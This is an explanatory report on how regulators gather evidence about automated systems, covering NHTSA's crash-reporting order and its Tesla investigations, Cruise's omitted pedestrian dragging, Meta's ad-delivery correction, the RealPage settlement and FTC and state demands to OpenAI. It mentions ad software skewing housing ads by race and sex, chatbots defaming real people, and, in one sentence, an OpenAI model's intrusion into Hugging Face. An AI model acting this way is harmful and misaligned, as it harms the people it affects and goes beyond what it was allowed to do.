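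The rules depend on how much of the driving the software does. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems, despite FSD's name. Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, do all the driving in at least some conditions. They include robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver.

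### The standing order

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. California has since adopted a similar idea for the developers of the most advanced AI models. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. Under it, the companies that NHTSA names must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or during the crash, and the crash:

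- killed someone or sent someone to a hospital
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car being struck
- set off an airbag in any vehicle
- led to a vehicle being towed, if an automated driving system was involved

Companies must also send monthly reports of many less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, but not Level 2 systems.

The 30-second window includes crashes in which a driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. A company must report a crash based on any information it receives, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the company must update its report when it learns something new but need not gather further details.

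Companies may ask to keep confidential three items that outsiders would want when trying to understand a failure: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted details of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA's own staff can still read the redacted details.

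A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and kept it unchanged. The agency rejected a suggestion to add near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies. It also said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

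When crash reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and later upgrade it to an engineering analysis. At either stage, it can send the company an information request, which carries the same maximum penalties. If the company recalls its cars, which may only require a software update, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

### The Autopilot investigation

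NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Staff questioned Tesla and rival carmakers by letter, discussed individual crashes with Tesla, and drove the cars themselves.

They reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 that occurred between early 2018 and August 2022, they examined video, data logs and event data recorders, which save a car's speed and braking around the moment of a crash. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

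| What staff concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver may have switched off automatic steering without realizing | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
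| The evidence did not settle the cause | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The frontal crashes formed the clearest pattern. In 109 of them, staff had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of the 109, it was at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 500 feet. Staff also checked how drivers had reacted in 135 incidents. In 82%, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all.

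These figures cannot show how often Autopilot makes drivers inattentive, because drivers who were watching the road mostly avoided such crashes and so are missing from the sample. NHTSA did not need that rate to find Tesla's requirements for staying engaged too weak, since the drivers who crashed had met them and still were not watching the road. The agency also compared Autopilot with rival systems and concluded that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak checks on drivers with software they could use widely. When a driver steered by hand, Autopilot's automatic steering switched off, while the rival systems paused and then resumed. NHTSA staff could observe that difference by driving the cars, without asking Tesla for anything.

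On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query, citing crashes of updated cars and concerns from its first tests of the remedy.

In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA noted that some owners had to find a menu and turn on part of the remedy themselves. The agency's test center found that drivers could change the setting while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know Tesla's reason for leaving two related updates out of the recall, which driving a car could not reveal. One update was meant to reduce hydroplaning crashes and the other to reduce crashes in high-speed turn lanes.

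### The crashes that nobody counted

Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash. Its cars can send crash data over the mobile network, but only if they have a signal and the antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat belt tensioner. NHTSA calculated from national data for 2021 that 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment, and its staff found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla's cars had not transmitted data. Tesla probably missed many of its less severe crashes, though the 18% figure covers all makes of car and does not measure the share Tesla missed.

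Most rival carmakers knew even less, because they relied mainly on customers to report crashes. A carmaker with good data can therefore appear more dangerous than one with poor data.

Suppose two carmakers' systems are equally safe, each with two crashes per million miles. Drivers have used the first system for 200 million miles and the second for 100 million. The first carmaker learns of every crash, while the second records only the 18% in which an airbag deploys.

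| | First carmaker | Second carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system engaged | 200 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that occurred | 400 | 200 |
| Crashes recorded | 400 | 36 |
| Recorded crashes per million miles | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The first system looks 11 times as dangerous as the second based on the number of recorded crashes. It still looks more than five times as dangerous per mile, because the carmakers count different kinds of crashes. The difference disappears only when an investigator counts the same kind of crash for both systems and then divides by miles.

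The standing order does not require companies to report miles driven or the number of cars on the road. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That total could have risen because the software got worse, because more people used it, or because Tesla got better at finding crashes.

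Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD, but the senators argued they were misleading. Citing a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with the broader federal category of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was active in the five seconds before it. If a driver sees the car heading for a barrier, takes over, and hits the barrier eight seconds later, the crash counts under the standing order but not in Tesla's figures. A fair comparison would also have to account for road type, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

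Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA was auditing Tesla over crash reports filed "several months or more" after the crashes. The deadline was generally one or five days from when the company learned of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

### Full Self-Driving and the wait for answers

FSD does more than Autopilot. It can follow a route through city streets and respond to traffic lights, though the driver must still supervise. NHTSA has been investigating its performance in poor visibility and its alleged traffic violations.

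NHTSA opened the visibility investigation in October 2024, after four crashes that companies had reported under the standing order. Tesla started removing radar from its system in mid-2021, so FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can blind them. By March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars.

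The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility the next day. NHTSA does not say when Tesla learned of the crash, so the seven-month gap does not by itself prove that the report was late. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

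Among the records Tesla had already handed over was a document titled "Radar Saves Us". In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with 24 numbered requests, the agency demanded the emails, meeting notes and test records behind it. It also demanded:

- monthly mileage since July 2024 for each model, divided between FSD, Autopilot and manual driving
- counts of how often the visibility detector was right and wrong, with ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers it
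- an explanation of Tesla's decision to change the color of one visibility alert from red to yellow and remove its chime
- Tesla's view of whether 15 public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions"

This letter is broader than most of the demands in lending or health care. The agency asked for the denominator that the standing order omits and for a sample of the training data, which investigators could otherwise see only with internal access.

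The answers were due on August 12. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency agreed the next day. The postponed answers included the "Radar Saves Us" material, the data on each crash, and Tesla's own tests.

The traffic investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, has moved no faster. It covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns reports that FSD ran red lights and drove into oncoming lanes. By December 3, when the agency sent *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the standing order and four media reports.

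Tesla had until January 19, 2026, to answer NHTSA's information request. On January 12, it told the agency that a keyword search had returned thousands of irrelevant records and that staff still had to read 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions. If one record in 20 were relevant, the roughly 416 incidents would take about 42 weeks. Tesla also objected that it was answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for ten of the questions to February 23.

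Electrek (2026) reported that in March NHTSA gave Tesla another extension, until April 13, to describe its tests and software changes. The new deadline was 12 weeks after the original. By agreement, these descriptions would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the original letter had covered every version.

Some of this delay is reasonable, because a hurried search would miss incidents. But Tesla can release new software while it prepares its answers, so NHTSA may receive a careful account of a version that few people still use. The agency partly allows for this by asking about any relevant change planned for the next 120 days.

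Tesla's robotaxis raise a different reporting problem, because a robotaxi that speeds past a school without hitting anything triggers no crash report. NHTSA has to learn about it some other way. In October 2026, the agency was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). It had also opened an audit into how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The audit opened on September 3, the day Tesla began commercial service with the car in Austin, Texas.

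### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported its most serious crash within a day but omitted that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and was programmed to respond to that by moving the taxi out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

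Cruise spoke to regulators by video call the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, later found that staff on the calls had tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what happened. Poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The written report Cruise sent NHTSA that day under the standing order described the impact but not the dragging, and a follow-up report also left it out. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the taxi moved again.

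California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the remaining footage and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video on October 3. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

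In September 2024, Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA and agreed to pay $1.5 million. The consent order also required it to report its fleet size, miles driven and traffic violations for at least two years, information that the standing order does not require. Two months later, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years on condition that Cruise met the terms. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

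Officials discovered the omission because the taxi had recorded what happened and they eventually shared what they knew with each other. The standing order requires a written account but not the video, so a regulator that relies on the account alone depends on the company's honesty. A simple safeguard is to ask for the complete recording, from well before the impact until the car's final stop.

### What a recording can settle

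Cruise's emails and messages could show who knew about the dragging and when, while the vehicle data showed that the taxi had stopped and then driven on. Such data can also capture behavior that the engineers never expected and so never wrote about.

NHTSA asked for data of this kind in its letter about traffic violations. For each crash, it wanted a timeline from Tesla starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what FSD perceived, what it planned to do, what it displayed to the driver, and whether the driver had hands on the wheel. If a car runs a red light, that timeline can show whether the software missed the light, misread its color, or recognized it and drove through anyway, and each of these failures needs a different fix. It can also show whether the driver had any warning.

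A log cannot show how the current software would behave in the same place. Tesla examined the nine visibility crashes and concluded that its later update might have affected three of them if the cars had been using it. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether a newer camera technique, called direct photon counting, would have helped in each crash. The agency was in effect asking the company under investigation to test how its own newer technology would have performed.

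Engineers can replay the recorded camera images through the new software and see whether it detects the fog sooner. The replay is reliable only until the new software would have braked or steered differently. After that, the cameras would have recorded a different scene, so the engineers have to simulate the rest, and the result depends on their assumptions about the road, the car and the driver.

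NHTSA can do some testing of its own because Tesla sells its cars to the public. Staff can drive the current version of FSD towards a dummy vehicle in artificial fog and see whether it warns them, which is a form of query access. They cannot recreate the low sun, dust and other traffic of a particular crash. They also cannot simply buy a robotaxi that a company operates only in its own fleet.

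## Meta and RealPage: consent decrees that require continued measurement or monitoring

Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook, so outside researchers could test how its software delivers ads. They bought ads and showed that the software steered some of them towards one sex or race, even when the advertisers had not requested this. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Facebook's owner, Meta, on terms that required the company to measure and reduce this skew. Three years later the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, that would limit the data RealPage can use and appoint a monitor to check compliance.

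### How an ad finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as all adults in one city, and sets a budget. Meta's software then decides which of those people do see it. Whenever there is a space to fill on someone's screen, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

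total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually chooses the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose Meta bids $1 per click for an apartment ad and predicts that women will click on it 3% of the time and men 2%. Leaving the quality score aside, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a woman and 2 cents when shown to a man. If the rival ads are worth 2.5 cents, the apartment ad wins every auction for a woman and loses every auction for a man, although the advertiser wanted to reach both. Rival bids can also cause a skew by themselves. If other companies pay more to reach women, an ad with the same value for everyone will mostly reach men.

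Researchers exposed skewed ad delivery by running two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and comparing who saw each one. The number of women online that day affects both ads equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors were the first to use this method. In the most extreme results of their 2019 experiments, the audience was 90% male for ads for lumber industry jobs and 85% female for ads for supermarket cashier jobs. Later audits found that job and education ads were delivered in skewed ways that might break anti-discrimination law.

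Investigators took years to act on such evidence. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint in August 2018 and charged the company in March 2019. The Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement on June 21, 2022, nearly six years after ProPublica first reported that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. Meta denied liability but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available. It agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to a housing advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to correct the skew in housing ads.

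### The Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defined what the new system had to measure, and Meta designed the mechanism. It works in four steps.

1. **Measure who could have seen the ad.** Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw, then calculates each group's share.
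2. **Measure who did see it.** Meta calculates the share of the ad's impressions, or showings, that went to each group. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race and ethnicity from surnames and ZIP codes, much as lending examiners do.
3. **Calculate the variance.** This is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares.
4. **Adjust delivery.** A machine learning model raises or lowers the ad's bid for each potential viewer to bring the shares closer together. The model does not receive the viewer's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement. Meta then measures again.

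The weighting in the first step affects what counts as equal treatment. If an audience has 500 men who each saw 30 ads last month and 500 women who each saw 20, the baseline is 60% male. The target for men would then be 60% of the impressions, although they make up half the audience.

Now take an ad with a baseline of 50% men and 50% women. After 1,000 impressions, 62% have gone to men and 38% to women, so the variance is 12%:

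½ × (|50% − 62%| + |50% − 38%|) = ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%

120 of the 1,000 impressions would have had to go to women instead of men. The system then lowers its bids for some viewers and raises them for others, so the next 1,000 impressions skew toward women.

| | Men | Women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | |
| First 1,000 impressions | 620 | 380 | 12% |
| Next 1,000, after adjustment | 460 | 540 | |
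| All 2,000 | 1,080 (54%) | 920 (46%) | 4% |

The measurement covers the ad's whole run, so an even split from then on would have reduced the variance only to 6%. The system has to favor women for a while to make up for the earlier skew.

### Targets and results

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numeric targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance no higher than 10%, or no higher than 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives the results for the first period, January to April 2023, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives those for May to August 2024. The table covers ads with at least 300 impressions.

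| Share of housing ads within the limit | First target | First result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

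Ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher targets, and Meta also met those in both periods. Even the final targets allowed considerable skew, since about one housing ad in five could exceed a 10% variance by race and more than two in five could exceed 5%.

### What the reviewer received

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify the results every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. For each ad, Guidehouse received a scrambled identification number, the start and end dates, the impressions each group could have received and did receive, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in every category.

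Guidehouse started from Meta's own counts, so an exact match is expected. The match rules out an arithmetic mistake, but the counts could still be wrong. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

Guidehouse partly made up for this by inventing users and ads, running them through its own version of the calculation, and comparing the output with Meta's. The comparison showed the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to its race estimates to protect users' privacy. In the first report, the average variance for the invented ads was 6.7% with the noise and 5.0% without it, and the noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The noise therefore probably made Meta's real results look worse than they were. Guidehouse later identified exceptions, such as when many ads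 sit just above a limit and the noise pushes some of them below it. It checked for that pattern in the 2024 data and found more ads just below the limits than just above.

The reviewer could have asked Meta for more. The settlement let it request any information it believed necessary to verify that Meta met the targets, and a dispute with Meta could end up in court. But requests for advertisers' costs or the number of people each ad reached would have been hard to justify as necessary for this.

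### What the targets left out

The targets count impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so if the baseline is also equal, the variance is zero.

Meta could also satisfy the formula by showing an ad to fewer people. If it cut the men's impressions in the worked example from 620 to 380 and left the women's at 380, the variance would fall to zero without any more women seeing the ad, which researchers call leveling down.

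Every ad above 300 impressions counts equally towards the targets, whether 1,000 or a million people see it. Using data on 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that if a company exempted a random 19% of ads, about 19% of impressions would escape correction, but if it exempted the largest 19%, 79% would. The estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and the researchers presented no evidence that Meta had exempted larger ads in this way. Guidehouse had impression counts for each ad and could have checked.

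The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the system measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, notes that the system also doesn't measure discrimination against combinations of groups. Suppose a baseline consists of equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and Meta shows the ad only to white men and Black women, in equal numbers. Half the impressions go to each sex and half to each race, so both variances are zero even though Black men and white women never see the ad.

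### Testing the system from outside

To test whether the system worked, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses. Each ad cost $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences by location to infer it.

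In all 18 pairs that measured race, the unlabeled ad had a variance above 10% and the labeled one a variance below 10%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline. They estimated it from the average delivery of the labeled ads, so those ads were bound to look close to it. The change in who saw the ads does not depend on that estimate. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the label and 43–44% Black with it.

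With the correction, the labeled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the advertiser paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, which is known as leveling down. The researchers then split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so fairer delivery did not have to reduce reach.

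Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, much closer to the unlabeled result. They tested only one ad, on three audiences, but the result suggests Meta applied the system less strictly where no court could enforce a target.

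Query access of this kind is cheap and open to anyone who can advertise. It could not have produced Guidehouse's figures, because the researchers' ads received about 1,500 impressions each and could not show how Meta treated large campaigns. Guidehouse had data on every housing ad above the minimum size but could not run an experiment. A reviewer with both the data and the ability to run experiments could have used its own test ads to check Meta's counts.

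### The end of the Meta decree

The court approved the settlement on June 27, 2022, for a term of four years. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight and regular review would last until June 27, 2026. The settlement had no automatic extension, though the two sides could have jointly asked the court to change it. Without such a change, Meta's duties to run the system, report its results and submit to review ended on June 27, 2026, as did the court's power to enforce them.

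The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system running after its term ends, or to announce it if Meta shuts the system down. It required Meta to keep the information it gave Guidehouse only during that term, so Meta may now delete records that an investigator would want for comparison. The department's promise not to sue Meta over the same conduct has also lapsed, but the department permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement.

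Anyone can repeat the paired test to check whether the system still works. If the housing label no longer changes who sees an ad, Meta has probably weakened or withdrawn the correction. The test cannot recreate the coverage figures, and a federal agency would have to open a new investigation to get them.

### RealPage and its customers' data

In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in a federal court in North Carolina. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing for tenants were giving the company nonpublic data about their apartments, such as rents on signed leases and expected vacancies. RealPage's software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to others. According to the department, the company had about 80% of the market for commercial software of this type. In January 2025 the plaintiffs added six large landlords to the suit.

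The department's Antitrust Division has its own power to issue civil investigative demands, and its lawyers built much of the complaint from internal documents and messages. RealPage had described its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". One executive told a landlord that competitors' data could reveal when the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". Another message came from a landlord who praised the software for using other subscribers' proprietary data, then added, "That's classic price fixing".

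Such documents are strong evidence of which data went into the software and what the company told its customers about the benefit. That was most of what the department needed, because its case concerned competitors sharing information. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much rents rose as a result. To measure the effect on one apartment's rent, someone would have to run the software with and without the competitors' data and find out whether the landlord had followed the recommendation.

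RealPage argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that its use of combined, anonymized data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies. A low vacancy rate is consistent with the claim about rents but does not prove it, because landlords could also fill apartments at rents above the competitive level. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the buildings with similar ones that did not use the software, or rerunning the software.

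### The proposed RealPage settlement

On November 24, 2025, the department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. Under its main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and not on active leases.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
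- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or brought competitors' prices into line.
- It may not survey landlords for competitively sensitive information, or discuss trends based on nonpublic data at its meetings about rent setting.

A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complied. The department could also inspect the company's records and interview its staff, as antitrust settlements usually allow. RealPage agreed to cooperate with the case against the landlords. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

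These terms still needed a judge's approval. The Tunney Act requires the department to publish a proposed antitrust settlement and take public comments for 60 days. The judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest, and can refuse to enter it.

### Measuring results or restricting data

The Meta settlement also restricted data by limiting the options advertisers could use to target housing ads. But it mainly required a result, which Meta could reach by any method it chose. If Meta had replaced its delivery software, the variance figures would still have shown any skew by sex or race. They would not have shown the cause, which Guidehouse did not need to know.

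RealPage's terms have the opposite weakness. A monitor who can examine the software's data sources can catch a forbidden one before it affects any tenant. But the main terms do not require anyone to measure rents, so RealPage could comply fully while rents stayed as high as before. Competitors' public listings remain available, and old data still helps estimate current rents. If rents in a city rise by 3% a year, a $2,000 lease signed 12 months ago suggests a rent of about $2,060 today. A landlord cannot learn from old data that a competitor cut its rents last week, though that may be the most important information when deciding whether to do the same.

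Periodic checks can miss changes between them. Guidehouse's figures covered whole four-month periods, which protected against a company behaving well only on the day of the inspection, but they averaged out short lapses. Suppose that, without the system, 60% of housing ads would have met the 10% limit for sex. If 93.7% normally met it with the system on, Meta could have switched the system off for almost 13 days of the 123-day period and still reached the 90.2% target, assuming it ran ads at a steady rate. The problem is worse for RealPage's monitor because the company can update its software at any time, so a model that the monitor approved in March may no longer be in use in April. The monitor would need a dated record of every version, like the inventory of models that Earnest must keep in Massachusetts.

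A monitor also gets access late, because a company accepts monitoring in exchange for the end of a lawsuit, and a court can enforce the terms only because it has a case before it. Investigators therefore have to build their case without that access. HUD needed reasonable cause to believe that Meta had broken the law before it could charge the company, and the Justice Department needed enough evidence to file an antitrust suit against RealPage. Earnest's annual tests also followed an investigation, and Rite Aid's testing duties would have applied only if it had resumed biometric surveillance.

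The first Guidehouse report on Meta came almost five years after HUD's complaint, when the settlement had only three years left. As of January 2025, the Justice Department's web page on the case listed five Guidehouse reports, the earliest covering ads that ran more than four years after the complaint.

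## Consumer chatbots: federal orders and state subpoenas

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so investigators can test the chatbot without permission from its maker, OpenAI. They cannot see other people's conversations, or OpenAI's records of its own tests and of complaints. Federal and state officials have been demanding records from the company since 2023, but when states began to sue OpenAI in 2026, they relied mainly on evidence that was already public.

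### The FTC's 2023 demand

In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. The agency wanted to know whether the company had broken consumer protection law by "putting personal reputations and data at risk", according to the law firm FKKS. ChatGPT can damage a reputation by generating a false statement about a real person, such as an accusation of a crime that never happened. The FTC asked OpenAI for:

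- the steps it had taken to assess whether its models could generate false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people, and to prevent them
- the data it had used for training, how far it had reviewed that data, and how it retrained a model to produce a new version
- its policies for assessing risks before it released a model
- complaints about any of the harms that OpenAI had itself called "safety challenges" when it released GPT-4
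- its advertisements and public statements about accuracy, and any research into how consumers understood its products

The FTC used OpenAI's own list of harms, which left little room to argue over definitions, the problem that made Pieces's error rate so hard to check. The request about false statements was weaker. It covered steps and policies, so a company could answer it fully without having measured how often its model defames people. FTC staff could have entered names themselves and checked the replies against the facts, but the results would have applied only to those names and the version of ChatGPT running that day.

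No complaint or settlement from this investigation is publicly known. On October 14, 2026, the FTC reportedly sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan relays an Axios report that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The 2023 demand had also covered marketing and privacy policies.

### The companion chatbot orders

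In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It wanted to study how chatbots that act as companions affect children and teenagers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines such products broadly enough to include a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, because people can ask it for emotional support or advice. Each company had 45 days to file a sworn report, and most questions covered the period since January 2022.

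The table sorts the main requests by the four questions that an investigator usually has to answer about an AI system.

| Question | What the FTC requested |
|---|---|
| What did the company know? | Assessments of harm before and after each release, the safeguards it considered and why it rejected any, the job title of whoever approved each release, concerns raised by employees, and research linking the chatbot to harm |
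| What did the chatbot do? | The underlying model, its standing instructions and filters, and, for each output the company had linked to a harm, the date, the user's age group and the company's response |
| How often did it do this? | Monthly users and time spent, complaints by topic, and statistics on sexually themed outputs, all by age group |
| What would it have done under other conditions? | Results of the company's own tests of safeguards, and its experiments on users |

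The most useful part of the FTC's order may be its request for information about companies' experiments, though the FTC did not ask to run any tests itself. The request covers A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Suppose a company gave half its teenage users a reminder to take a break, and they chatted for 10% less time than the other half. This would show how the reminder changed real users' behavior, in a larger test than any outsider could run. If the company then dropped the reminder, its files might also show whether it did so because of the lost time. However, the company may have measured time spent without ever measuring distress.

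Answers about how often harm occurs are less reliable because, as with carmakers' crash reports, a company that looks harder for harm will have more to report. The FTC partly allowed for this by asking how each company detected harm, whether by software, human review or complaints.

The agency also anticipated the difficulty it had met at Rite Aid. Within 14 days, each company had to identify every question it could not fully answer because someone else held the information, and name the holder. A company that had built its chatbot on another developer's model had to identify the developer and produce the contract. An investigator who included both requests in a first letter to a deployer would learn within weeks whom to ask next.

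No report from the study is publicly known. The FTC took almost four years to complete a similar study of social media companies, from its orders in December 2020 to its report in September 2024. Any report on chatbots will describe confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. Parents might learn that some of the seven companies skipped a safety test, but not which ones.

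### The multistate subpoena

On June 12, 2026, several state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. They asked for internal documents on subjects including its handling of user data, the safety of minors and its advertising, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites the New York Times. New York and Colorado were among the states leading the investigation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) did not give the number of states involved. On June 13, the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no reply by publication.

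OpenAI said it would respond constructively. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), the company said it had built software to predict users' ages, released tools for parents, and banned advertising aimed at children. The states have not published the subpoena or anything OpenAI produced in response. In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa separately demanded information about an OpenAI model's intrusion into another AI company, Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

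### What Florida's complaint rests on

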